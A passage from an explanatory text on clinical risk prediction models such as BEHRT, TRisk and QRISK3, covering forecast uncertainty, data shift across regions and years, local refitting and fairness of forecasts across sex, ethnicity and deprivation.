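One way to estimate this second kind is to train several versions of the model, each from a different random start or on a different part of the data, and see how much their predictions differ. Suppose five versions put Joan's risk at 6%, 9%, 12%, 16% and 22%. A doctor could see both the average and the range. Lübberstedt and colleagues trained five models in this way and averaged their logits, which would give Joan a risk of 12.0%, compared with 13.0% from averaging the percentages. They wanted a better forecast rather than a range, and the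 median AUROC fell from 0.740 to about 0.70 without the averaging. The individual models must therefore have differed quite often in which patients they ranked as higher risk.

Training five large transformers takes a lot of computation, but other methods need less. A developer can repeat a forecast with random parts of a single network switched off each time and record how much the answer varies. A Bayesian model gives some of its weights, often only those in the last layer, a range of plausible values instead of a single number, so each forecast is also a range. Running more simulations can remove the sampling noise from simulated futures, but only more or better data can reduce uncertainty about the weights.

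A wide range can be a useful warning that a patient might have a rare combination of diseases or a very short record, and a doctor could respond by ordering a test or relying less on the forecast. A narrow range is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the versions give similar forecasts. If all five were trained on data that excluded people who died early, or that counted as healthy anyone who left, they will share the same error. In the Manchester study, random forests from two of the software packages gave almost the same range of risks, and both ranges were too low. Similarly, if a model has no input for the general practice, the range will not widen for a practice whose patients have twice the usual rate of disease.

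The ranges themselves are also hard to test. If a model puts Joan's risk of heart failure between 8% and 17%, neither developing it nor avoiding it would prove the range wrong. Researchers can check ranges only in simulations like Ebrahim's, where they know each patient's true risk.

Prediction sets offer a guarantee that researchers can test, but it means little for rare diseases. The method returns a set of possible outcomes ("event", "no event" or both) instead of a risk, and the set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome for, say, 95% of patients. If 3% of patients develop the disease, a method that answers "no event" for everyone meets this guarantee because it is right for 97% of patients, even though it misses every case.

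## What happens in a new place or a later year

Developers train a model on patients from certain practices and years, and doctors use it on different patients, usually several years later. Researchers call a difference between the two groups' data a data shift. After a shift, a model that did well in its developers' tests may rank patients by risk less accurately, give risk percentages that are too high or too low, or both.

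### Three kinds of data shift

Let *x* be a patient's record and *y* be whether the patient develops the disease. There are two ways to write the probability of a particular record and outcome occurring together:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

In a covariate shift, the mix of records *P*(*x*) changes, but the risk for each record, *P*(*y*|*x*), does not. A seaside town with many retired people has more diabetes and high blood pressure than the rest of the country, but a woman with Joan's history may have the same risk there as elsewhere. A model that has learned her risk correctly stays calibrated, but it may be less reliable for types of patients that were rare in its training data.

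In a prior probability shift, the event rate *P*(*y*) changes, but the people who develop the disease have the same kinds of record as before. For example, heart failure might become rarer over a decade. Everyone's odds change by the same factor. If the event rate falls from 4% to 2%, the factor is 0.49, and a patient's risk of 12% becomes 6.3%. The old model still ranks patients correctly, but its forecast for this patient is almost twice the true risk.

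Concept shift means the relation between a patient's record and their risk changes, more for some patients than for others. For example, if a hospital starts giving everyone a heart scan before surgery, a model trained when doctors scanned only patients with suspected heart failure will rank the surgical patients too high for heart failure risk.

### BEHRT's lead before any shift

Li and colleagues (2022) measured how such shifts affect BEHRT and six other models. Three were Cox models with the predictors of QRISK3, ASSIGN (a Scottish score) and Framingham (an American one). The other three were random forests, which average many decision trees, built on the same three sets of predictors. The researchers refitted every model to their own cohort of English patients aged 35 and over, so "QRISK3" here means QRISK3's predictors with new weights for each disease, not the score that GPs use.

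They began with an internal test. They split the patients at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used once for testing. Each cell gives AUROC, then average precision.

| Model | Heart failure | Stroke | Coronary heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHRT | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| QRISK3 | 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.44 | 0.84 / 0.46 |
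| Random forest, QRISK3 predictors | 0.90 / 0.31 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.85 / 0.49 |
| ASSIGN | 0.89 / 0.23 | 0.86 / 0.36 | 0.83 / 0.39 |
| Random forest, ASSIGN predictors | 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.86 / 0.37 | 0.83 / 0.40 |
| Framingham | 0.88 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.83 / 0.43 |
| Random forest, Framingham predictors | 0.88 / 0.30 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.84 / 0.44 |

For heart failure, BEHRT's lead over QRISK3 is modest in AUROC but very large in average precision, which depends mostly on the top of the ranking. A model that placed three quarters of the future cases above everybody else, and ranked the remaining quarter with an AUROC of only 0.82, would have an overall AUROC of 0.955 and an average precision of at least 0.75, close to BEHRT's figures. It is unclear how BEHRT could separate so many future cases so clearly from other patients up to five years ahead.

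The study rules out several explanations for the gap between BEHRT and the other models. The event rate cannot explain it, because every model was tested on the same patients. Outdated weights cannot explain it either, because the researchers refitted all the other models. QRISK3's rigid formula accounts for little of the gap, because a random forest can learn complex interactions among the same predictors and still reached only 0.31. The gap is also not due to chance, because the confidence intervals extend only about 0.02 on each side of BEHRT's score.

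Li and colleagues attribute BEHRT's advantage to its use of the whole patient history and its timing. But they did not test a random forest with all 6,366 of BEHRT's codes, or BEHRT on records without dates, so the comparison cannot separate the value of timing from the value of having far more inputs. Some of the rival models' inputs were also poor, with smoking status missing for 71% of patients and ethnicity for 62%. Excluding censored patients and including diagnoses made soon after the index date may also have favoured BEHRT.

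### Patients from unseen regions

For the regional test, Li and colleagues held back three regions in the north of England, which had 23% of the patients, and trained the models on the rest of the country.

| Disease | BEHRT, internal | BEHRT, unseen regions | QRISK3, internal | QRISK3, unseen regions | BEHRT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.059, then 0.026 |
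| Stroke | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.865 | 0.083, then 0.067 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.951 | 0.929 | 0.838 | 0.830 | 0.113, then 0.099 |

BEHRT still ranked patients by risk better than the other models for all three diseases, but its scores fell the most. No other model's score fell by more than 0.014. For heart failure, BEHRT lost over half of its lead when the models were tested on patients farther north.

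Li and colleagues explain that deep learning models are very good at learning the associations in their training population, some of which don't hold elsewhere. They add that this is not overfitting, because BEHRT did well on new patients from the regions it was trained on. That distinction is fair, but the forecasts are still less reliable in other regions. BEHRT uses thousands of codes, so it can learn many more local patterns than a Cox model with about twenty established risk factors. Li and colleagues do not identify which codes caused the drop in performance.

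This was also a fairly easy test, because the northern practices belonged to the same health service, used the same coding system and contributed records from the same years. Without average precision for the unseen regions, it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.80 and 0.27 would remain there.

### Older models on newer patients

The researchers trained the models on patients with index dates up to 2000 and tested them on each later year up to 2010. Every model's AUROC fell as the gap widened, more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. BEHRT and the random forests lost more than the Cox models, though BEHRT kept the highest score. Calibration also got worse, most for heart failure. BEHRT remained the best calibrated, followed by QRISK3, whose errors were largest for high-risk patients.

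Li and colleagues then looked for the cause. The heart failure rate in their cohort had changed substantially over the years, while the rates of stroke and coronary heart disease had not, which fits the pattern in the calibration results. They checked for changes in the inputs with the population stability index, which compares the share of patients in each category of a predictor before (*p*) and after (*q*):

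$$\text{PSI} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

For example, if the share of patients with a recorded smoking status rose from 30% to 50%, the index would be 0.17. Li and colleagues treated values below 0.1 as minor, and only systolic blood pressure and smoking status had higher values. Because the inputs had changed so little, they suggest, by elimination, that concept shift may explain much of the lost accuracy. However, the index is calculated for one predictor at a time, so a change in how predictors combine would not show up in it.

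Nobody could have trained these models in 2000, because the five-year outcomes of patients assessed that year were not known until 2005. The researchers ran a more realistic test that left a five-year gap between the training patients and the test patients. They repeated it five times, moving both groups forward by a year each time. With yearly retraining, AUROC varied by less than 2% over the whole period, but the calibration curves barely improved, especially for heart failure.

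The five-year wait helps explain why. Suppose the true risk for patients with a particular record falls steadily, from 12% for those assessed in 2000 to 8% for those assessed in 2010. A model for use in 2010 can learn only from patients assessed by 2005, whose risk was 10% or more, so it will forecast at least 10% when the true risk is 8%. If the trend continues, a year later the newest training patients have a risk of 9.6% and the new patients 7.6%, so retraining lowers the forecast but doesn't narrow the gap. The error doesn't affect how patients are ranked if it is similar for everyone. Recalibrating on recent patients involves the same delay, although a developer could watch for drift sooner by comparing predicted and observed diagnoses in the first year.

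### Falling cardiovascular risk in England

A long-term change in how common a disease is, called a secular trend, can affect simple scores just as badly. In *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020) studied 3.86 million people in CPRD who had no cardiovascular disease and had never been prescribed a statin. They fitted a Cox model with QRISK3's predictors to the 3.05 million people who entered the study before 2010, then used it to forecast five-year risk for the 803,000 who entered later.

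The model was well calibrated for the earlier group but overestimated risk for the later one. One sentence in the paper's results has "under-prediction" instead, but the average risks and the discussion show that this is an error. The later patients were younger and had fewer illnesses, but the model already accounted for these differences. When Pate and colleagues added the date of entry as a predictor, the average forecast for the later group fell by about a third and came much closer to the observed risk.

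| Average five-year risk forecast for the later group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trend | 1.28% | 1.91% |
| With the trend | 0.83% | 1.27% |
| Without the trend, assuming nobody starts a statin | 1.29% | 1.94% |
| With the trend, assuming nobody starts a statin | 0.86% | 1.31% |

The last two rows show results from a test of whether statins caused the decline. If they had, the lower forecasts would be misleading, since patients would seem not to need a statin only because earlier patients had taken one. Pate and colleagues used a marginal structural model to estimate the risk if nobody started a statin. The model weights patients so that, in the weighted data, starting a statin no longer depends on how their risk factors have changed. The trend was almost as strong as before.

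A rough calculation supports this. Each year, 10 to 20 of every 1,000 people started a statin, so at most about 10% started one within five years. Statins lowered those people's rate of disease by 20 to 30%, which would reduce the overall rate by no more than 3%.

Pate and colleagues did not establish what caused the rest. They suggest other drugs, changes in lifestyle and changes in how practices record disease as possible causes, although changes in recording by practices should have less effect on the hospital and death records that supplied many of the events. They want other databases to confirm the trend before anyone changes the scores in use. If the same one-third reduction applied to ten-year scores, everyone with a score between 10% and 15% would drop below NICE's threshold for offering a statin.

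Adding the date also carries a risk, because the model has to extend a past trend into years it has no data for. If the decline stopped, its forecasts would become too low. CEHR-BERT, which also takes the date as an input, would have the same problem, while BEHRT cannot follow such a trend.

### Frozen models and refitted ones

When researchers take a model to a new hospital, they can leave all its weights unchanged, or "frozen", or first refit some of them on local patients. Testing the frozen model shows how it would perform if the hospital installed it as delivered, while testing after refitting shows how good a starting point the original model is. Li and colleagues tested frozen models in the northern regions, and Delphi-2M's developers tested theirs frozen in Denmark.

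"External validation" can mean either kind of test, so a reader learns little from the term alone. For example, Oncoformer, a cancer model from July 2026, was trained on health records and chest X-rays from a Chinese cohort of 3.67 million people and validated on external cohorts that included UK Biobank. Its reported AUROC is 0.869 for predicting cancer up to a year before diagnosis. To judge how well it might work in a British hospital, a reader needs the result for British patients alone and a list of any weights refitted for them.

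Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) carried out both kinds of test in *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality in heart failure*. Their model, TRisk, is a version of BEHRT with a survival output. It estimates a heart failure patient's risk of dying from any cause within three years. They trained it on 304,152 patients from 1,063 English practices and tested it, without retraining, on 99,382 patients from 355 others. Its C-index was 0.845, compared with 0.728 for a version of the established MAGGIC heart failure score adapted to the same records. Both models were well calibrated.

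Because Rao and colleagues chose the 355 practices at random, the test patients came from the same parts of England and the same years as the training patients. This is an easier test than BEHRT's, which used patients from unseen regions. MAGGIC was also at a disadvantage, because the records had no measurements of how much blood the heart pumps with each beat and no symptom grade for 96.6% of patients. Rao and colleagues reply that a C-index of about 0.73 is normal for MAGGIC in other studies.

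The researchers picked each patient's index date at random between the heart failure diagnosis and the end of follow-up. For a patient who died six months after diagnosis, every possible date is within six months of death, so the test probably includes a larger share of patients close to death than a clinic would see on a typical day.

For the American test, Rao and colleagues refitted the English model on 40% of the 21,767 heart failure patients in MIMIC-IV and tested it on the other 60%, where its C-index was 0.802. They report that refitting added about 0.04 and improved calibration, which implies that the English model scored about 0.76 without refitting. A model trained from scratch on the American patients alone also did worse than the refitted one. The paper describes TRisk as well calibrated in both countries, but for the American patients this refers to the refitted model.

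### What local refitting can achieve

Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, compared two degrees of refitting. They used CLMBR, the Stanford transformer, which has 141 million parameters and was pre-trained on the records of 2.57 million patients. They applied it to inpatients at the Toronto children's hospital, whose median age was 7, and to the adult patients in MIMIC-IV, whose median age was 56. The eight tasks included predicting death in hospital, a long stay and abnormal blood results.

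The lighter approach froze the transformer and used its summary of each patient as the input to a logistic regression trained on local outcomes. The heavier approach first continued the transformer's pre-training on local records. Both were compared with boosted trees trained entirely at each hospital.

| Model | AUROC, Toronto | AUROC, MIMIC-IV | ECE, Toronto | ECE, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
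| Local boosted trees | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Stanford transformer, local final step | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| The same, with local pre-training | 0.901 | 0.848 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The AUROC gains from the lighter approach could be due to chance, but those from local pre-training are statistically significant. After local pre-training, 128 labelled patients per task were enough to match the average AUROC of boosted trees trained on all the data.

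The low calibration errors don't show how well a finished model would be calibrated at a new hospital, because the final step was always trained on local data. That step could learn, for example, that 6.0% of Toronto patients returned within 30 days, compared with 0.6% in MIMIC-IV. If the final step had been trained at one hospital and used unchanged at the other, it would have carried over the first hospital's rate.

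The Stanford model also ignored any code outside its vocabulary. As a result, it processed 51% fewer events in Toronto than a transformer pre-trained there, and 31% fewer in MIMIC-IV. It still did well on most tasks, perhaps because the most common and most informative codes are shared across hospitals. It was weaker at predicting long stays in Toronto, where its AUROC was 0.839 even after local pre-training, compared with 0.866 for the local trees. How long a child stays may depend on the hospital's discharge practices, which the trees could learn from all the local codes.

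A large hospital has less need for a model trained elsewhere. When Guo and colleagues pre-trained a transformer from scratch on the records of up to 1.6 million Toronto patients, it performed about as well as the Stanford model with local pre-training. But the Stanford model reached that level with a tenth of the Toronto records, or with 40% of those in MIMIC-IV. Needing fewer records matters most to smaller hospitals, though some will lack the computing power for any pre-training.

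How well a forecast transfers also depends on what it predicts. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports tests of the Munich blood-test transformer, built by Lübberstedt and colleagues, on outside data from MIMIC-IV and a myeloma study called CoMMpass. The model transferred best for kidney and metabolic complications and less well for infections. A likely reason is that a creatinine result means much the same in Munich and Boston, while a recorded infection depends more on how readily doctors test for infection and enter the code.

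## Whether forecasts are equally reliable for different groups

Doctors also test for and record a disease more readily in some patients than in others at the same hospital. A model can therefore be well calibrated for a whole population and still give forecasts that are too low for one group within it, such as women or people in poor areas. It may also rank the members of that group by risk less accurately. An average over all patients can hide both problems, because it mostly reflects the largest group.

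### How unequal forecasts arise

Models have less data on people who get less care. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes work by Juhn and colleagues on models that predict asthma in children. In the poorest quarter of families, 41% of children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children. The balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for children with and without asthma, was 1.35 times as high in the poorest quarter. The review attributes this partly to the gaps in the records.

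Patients with thin records tend to get forecasts closer to the average, which can disadvantage them even if the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000 will develop heart failure. In the group with full records, a model gives 200 people a 30% risk and 800 a 5% risk. In the group with thin records, it gives 200 a 14% risk and 800 a 9% risk. All four percentages match the share of people who will develop the disease. But a clinic that offers a heart scan to everyone above 10% will offer one to 60 of the future cases in the group with full records and only 28 in the other. With a cut-off of 20%, it would offer none to the group with thin records. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the same effect, in which groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme forecasts, so fewer of their members are selected.

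Late diagnosis is harder to detect because it changes the recorded outcome. Suppose 10% of people in two groups develop heart failure within five years, but in one group doctors diagnose only seven of every ten cases in that time. The records then show a 7% risk for that group, and a model trained on them will forecast 7%. A calibration test on the same records will not reveal the error. To detect it, researchers would need separate evidence, such as heart scans of a random sample from both groups.

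A similar error can occur when developers predict something that only stands in for illness. The best-known case is an American algorithm for predicting patients' future health needs, described in a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) explains that the algorithm used healthcare costs as its measure of need, took no account of unequal access to care, and underestimated the needs of Black patients compared with those of White patients. If two patients are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other only $7,000 because of trouble getting appointments, an accurate forecast of cost will rank the second patient as less needy. Diagnosis codes measure illness more directly than costs do, but they also depend on patients seeing a doctor.

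The training population can also differ from the patients a model is meant for. Delphi-2M was trained on data from UK Biobank, which has a larger share of white British people than the UK as a whole and whose volunteers are on average wealthier and better educated. If volunteers from poor areas are healthier than their neighbours, the model will underestimate the neighbours' risk. Delphi-2M also predicts much higher rates of hospital-recorded diseases for people who already have a hospital diagnosis, so its forecasts would be too low for a group whose hospital records are more often missing.

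Small groups are also at a disadvantage because ordinary training minimises the average error, so a pattern that holds for 1% of patients hardly affects the result. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* notes that such training favours the majority and can suppress warning signs specific to minorities.

### Three definitions of equal reliability

Calibration within groups means that about 12% of the women given a 12% forecast have the event, and so do about 12% of the men given that forecast. Equal error rates mean that, at a treatment threshold, every group has the same true positive rate (sensitivity) and the same false positive rate (the share of people without the event whom the model flags). Equal predictive value means that every group has the same precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the event.

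A person who is going to fall ill has most reason to care about the true positive rate, and a person the model has flagged, about the predictive value. To treat both fairly, a model would seem to need all three properties, but in most populations it cannot have all three at once.

### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose a share *p* of a group of *N* people will have the event. The model correctly flags *pN* × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who stay healthy gives the false positive rate:

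$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same predictive value and true positive rate but different event rates, their false positive rates must differ. Event rates differ between men and women, for example. In *Sex inequalities in cardiovascular risk prediction*, Elliott, Bodinier and colleagues (2024) followed 304,356 UK Biobank volunteers for a median of 12 years, and 5.0% of the women and 9.8% of the men had a cardiovascular event. The table uses rounded event rates of 5% for women and 10% for men, with an assumed true positive rate of 80% and predictive value of 20% in both groups.

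| Per 1,000 people | Event rate 5% | Event rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Will have the event | 50 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Will not have the event | 950 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 36% |

A healthy member of the higher-risk group is about twice as likely to get a false positive as a healthy member of the lower-risk group. Reducing the higher-risk group's false positive rate to 17% while still detecting 80% of its cases would raise its positive predictive value to about 35%, so the two groups would then differ in predictive value.

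*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes this conflict in tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a version that needs no threshold. In that version, the conflict is among three conditions: forecasts are calibrated within each group, people who will have the event get the same average forecast in both groups, and likewise for people who will not.

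A short calculation shows the difficulty. Let *m*₁ be a group's average forecast for people who will have the event and *m*₀ its average for people who will not. If the model is calibrated, the average forecast for the whole group must equal the event rate *p*, so

$$p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0 = p, \qquad m_0 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-m_1)$$

If future cases have an average forecast of 30% in both groups, the average forecast for people who stay healthy will be 3.7% in a group with a 5% event rate and 7.8% in a group with a 10% event rate. These averages can match only if the event rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with an average forecast of 100% for future cases. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the event rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any method of forecasting, including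 a doctor's judgement.

Equal event rates make it possible to meet the conditions but do not guarantee it. In the heart scan example, both groups had a 10% event rate and calibrated forecasts, but the clinic reached 60% of future cases in one group and 28% in the other.

Real models show similar gaps. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, which uses Jordanian health records, reports acceptable calibration in both sexes. But at a single threshold, the model flagged 90% of the men who had the outcome and 51% of those who did not. For women, the figures were 76% and 20%. The model also ranked risk more accurately among women (AUROC 0.854) than among men (0.757), so different event rates may not be the only cause of the gap.

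### Which definition matters in medicine

The argument over these definitions began in criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool used in American courts, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Later analyses found that its risk estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true, and they support different judgements of the tool.

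The most common fairness criterion in medicine is equal sensitivity across groups, with or without equal specificity, according to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*. The article calls the choice of criterion a policy decision because errors have different consequences in, for example, screening and critical-care triage. Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness measures in 42 papers, only 19 of them designed for health care. They recommend comparing AUROC between groups and presenting any single-number measure of calibration with a calibration plot for each group. They consider true and false positive rates useful if researchers report them together, but warn that many thresholds have no clinical justification.

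Calibration within groups is the most basic requirement for a forecast that a GP reads as a percentage. If a forecast of 12% meant a real risk of 15% for men and 9% for women, a GP who knew this would have good reason to treat the same forecast differently for men and women. But good calibration is not enough, as the group with thin records shows.

Matos and colleagues also argue for a minimum acceptable standard in every group rather than equality by any means. This seems sensible, since a developer could equalise two AUROCs by making the better one worse. They point out that 48 of the 63 measures depend on the recorded outcomes being correct, so they cannot detect late diagnosis. Most of the others compare how often the model flags patients in each group, but a perfect model would fail that test if the disease really were more common in one group.

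Equal error rates may also not produce equal outcomes for patients. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) studied UTICalc, which estimates the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. It recommends taking a urine sample with a catheter if the chance is 2% or more. The 2018 version used whether the child was Black as a predictor. The 2022 version replaced race with the length of the fever and any previous infection, which brought the true positive rates for Black and other children closer together.

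After the change, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Among the 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Anderson and colleagues used a decision tree to estimate the value of the results, on a scale based on what an insurer or patient might pay. The average was 0.950 for both versions. They conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to significantly fairer outcomes.

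That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. The gap between the two groups more than halved, from 0.015 to 0.007. The reported p-value for this change is 0.44, which is hard to reconcile with a standard deviation only a third as large as the change. The scale also measures costs, which can be a poor measure of patients' welfare, as the Obermeyer study showed. The paper makes a more persuasive case that researchers should measure outcomes as well as predictions.

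### Subgroup tests of transformer models

Until recently, many developers did not examine fairness. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers 45 prominent papers, found in a November 2023 search, on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. None of the papers evaluated a fairness measure.

Studies that compare transformers' forecasts across groups have mostly compared how well the models rank people by risk. In the preprint *Refined selection of individuals for preventive cardiovascular disease treatment*, Rao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a version of TRisk that forecasts ten-year cardiovascular risk for people in England. They calculated its C-index separately for men and women and for different levels of area deprivation. TRisk ranked people better than QRISK3 in each group, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers reported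 no evidence of bias "at least in major patient subgroups".

However, the preprint reports calibration only for all patients together, so its forecasts could be too high for women and too low for men without the subgroup analysis showing it. *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, which covers the heart failure version of TRisk, also describes subgroup analyses of discrimination. The benchmark *FoMoH* (2025) measures fairness as the gap in how well models rank patients by risk between the sexes and between Black and White patients, the only two racial groups it compares.

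Shmatko and colleagues examined both disease rates and how well Delphi-2M ranks people by risk. In UK Biobank, white participants have lower recorded rates of disease, and rates rise with deprivation. Delphi-2M's predictions follow both trends, although neither ethnicity nor deprivation is an input. The model must be using related information in people's diagnoses, weight, smoking and drinking. Matching the direction of a trend is weaker evidence of reliability than matching the observed rate in each group.

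Shmatko and colleagues tested ranking by comparing each group's AUROC for a disease with the average across groups, and they listed the diseases for which the model might be biased. Because they made many comparisons, they required very strong evidence before counting a difference. This limits false alarms but makes real differences in small groups easy to miss. By a rough calculation, if a group had 50 cases of a disease, the average AUROC was 0.70 and there were 1,000 comparisons, the group's AUROC would have to differ from the average by about 0.17 to count as significant.

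A transformer can also narrow the gap between groups without making the forecasts useful. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*, 92% of the patients were men. With administrative data alone, the model TransformEHR had an AUROC of 0.616 for men and 0.556 for women, compared with 0.566 and 0.494 for an older ensemble model. TransformEHR reduced the gap from 0.072 to 0.060, but its ranking of women was still only slightly better than chance.

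Some recent studies examine calibration by group. *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention* tested a BERT model on UK records. Predicted and observed risks were close for women at low and middle risk, but the forecasts were too high for the highest-risk people of both sexes, especially men. *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* plots calibration separately by sex and by race and ethnicity, and reports good agreement between predicted and observed risks for a conventional survival model in people with type 2 diabetes.

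*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* reports an audit of a model that predicts death within 30 days for intensive care patients. AUROC varied only from 0.88 to 0.91 between racial groups, but the gap between predicted and observed risk was 2.4 percentage points for 895 Black patients and 3.0 points, in the opposite direction, for 1,826 patients whose race was "other or unknown". If about a tenth of these patients died, chance alone would typically produce a gap of one point or less. The researchers flagged both groups for recalibration before any use of the model. They tested many subgroups without correcting for the number of tests, so these gaps need confirmation in new data.

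### When nobody recorded ethnicity

Researchers can audit forecasts by ethnicity only if the records include it. In the English cohort that Li and colleagues used to compare BEHRT with QRISK3, ethnicity was unknown for 62.4% of patients (683,961 of 1,096,275). Of those with a recorded ethnicity, 97% were white. The cohort included 1,659 patients recorded as Caribbean, 853 as Black African and 338 as Bangladeshi.

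If the overall heart failure rate of 3.3% applied to the Black African patients, about 28 of them would be cases. Chance could easily make the actual number as low as 18 or as high as 38, so a model whose forecasts were wrong by a third for this group might still pass a calibration test. The same rate would give about 11 cases among the Bangladeshi patients, so an even larger percentage error could go undetected in that group.

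Reliability is also hard to judge for patients whose ethnicity was not recorded. Li and colleagues filled in missing predictors statistically, which allows a score such as QRISK3 to be calculated but cannot show how well it works for people whose ethnicity is unknown. Patients with a recorded ethnicity may also see doctors more often, so results for them may not apply to everyone else. In the intensive care audit, the largest calibration gap was in the group that included patients of unknown race.

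*KAISEN* (2026), which tests audit methods on artificial data with known disparities, lists three possible reasons why an audit finds no disparity: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for one to be detected. The output looks the same in each case, so an audit should report the number of events in each group, a confidence interval, and the number of patients left out because their group was unknown.

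### Why leaving sex out does not remove it

TRisk does not receive the patient's sex or area deprivation as inputs. But transformers trained on health records can infer sex from other codes, according to earlier analyses that Rao and colleagues cite. Patterns of visits and earlier care can also reveal something about a patient's neighbourhood or access to doctors.

Leaving sex out can also make forecasts worse for patients whose codes do not reveal it, such as Joan. Suppose equal numbers of women and men have a record like hers, and the women have a 4% risk and the men an 8% risk. A model that cannot tell them apart will forecast 6% for everyone, which is right on average but too high for the women and too low for the men. Patients with short records are the most likely to be affected, because they have the fewest codes that reveal their sex.

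Removing race raises similar questions, although race in a risk score often stands in for social conditions. PREVENT, the American cardiovascular score introduced in 2023, dropped race as a predictor and added a deprivation index based on the patient's zip code, as *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* explains. Where racial groups live in different areas, the index will still carry some information about race. Developers can find out whether removing a predictor made forecasts fairer only by checking the results in each group, so they still need to record which group each patient belongs to.

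### What the remedies gain and cost

The most direct way to correct wrong percentages is to recalibrate each group separately, which would change the 6% forecast to 4% for women and 8% for men. With a threshold of 5%, the model would have flagged all of these patients before recalibration but would flag only the men afterward. Calibration would improve, but the true positive rate for women would fall to zero.

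Recalibrating by group also requires knowing each patient's group and having enough outcomes in that group. In Ebrahim's simulations, recalibrating a good model on 100 patients more than doubled its error, so recalibrating forecasts for 338 Bangladeshi patients could easily make them worse. If a group's diagnoses come late, recalibration will fit the forecasts to an observed rate that is too low.

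Reweighting makes patients from a small group count for more during training. This can help if the model has missed patterns specific to the group, but it adds no new information. If each of 853 patients counts a hundred times, every chance pattern among them also counts a hundred times. Developers can also add a penalty to the training loss when true positive rates differ between groups. If the groups have different event rates, equalizing these rates may make the model less well calibrated. The review that describes the asthma study cites one case in which fairness constraints reduced disparities with little loss of accuracy, while *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* warns of lower overall accuracy and uneven gains for minorities.

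Another option is to train a separate model for each group. *Mitigating health inequities with machine learning* compared such models with a single shared one, using the records of 2.4 million people in England who had caught COVID-19. The models predicted cardiovascular events in the following year for six broad ethnic categories and 19 narrower ones. The separate models generally had about the same discrimination and net benefit as the shared one, and somewhat better calibration. AUROC improved by 2.0% for the African group and 5.9% for the Arab group, although the Arab gain varied widely between models. Separate models therefore seem worthwhile for some groups, but a model trained only on a small group can't learn from everyone else's data.

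Using a different risk threshold for each group changes who gets treated without changing the forecasts. Elliott and colleagues found that QRISK3's usual 10% threshold identified 53.7% of the men who went on to have a cardiovascular event but only 16.8% of the women. Fewer women reach 10% because their risk is lower on average. Poor ranking doesn't explain the gap, since the C-statistic was 0.70 for men and 0.72 for women. Lowering the threshold to 5% for women raised the share of these women identified to 58.5%.

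The drawback is more false alarms. How many more can be calculated from the published counts for the pooled cohort equations, an older American score. At the American threshold of 7.5%, this score caught 65.1% of men's events and 24.0% of women's.

| | Men, 7.5% threshold | Women, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People with an event whom the score flagged | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| People without an event whom it flagged | 40.1% | 25.0% |
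| Flagged people who had an event | 15.0% | 9.5% |

The lower threshold for women brings the model's sensitivity for them much closer to its sensitivity for men, but it would flag about ten women for each one who has an event, compared with fewer than seven men. A woman with a 6% risk would be offered treatment while a man with the same risk would not. Whether that is fair depends on how much each would gain from treatment, which cannot be judged from risk alone.

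Collecting more data can add information to a sparse record, which none of these adjustments does. In the study of veterans, adding information on patients' social circumstances and behaviour raised the ensemble model's AUROC from 0.494 to 0.525 for women and from 0.566 to 0.592 for men, a slightly larger gain for women.

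## Choosing whom to treat from a predicted risk

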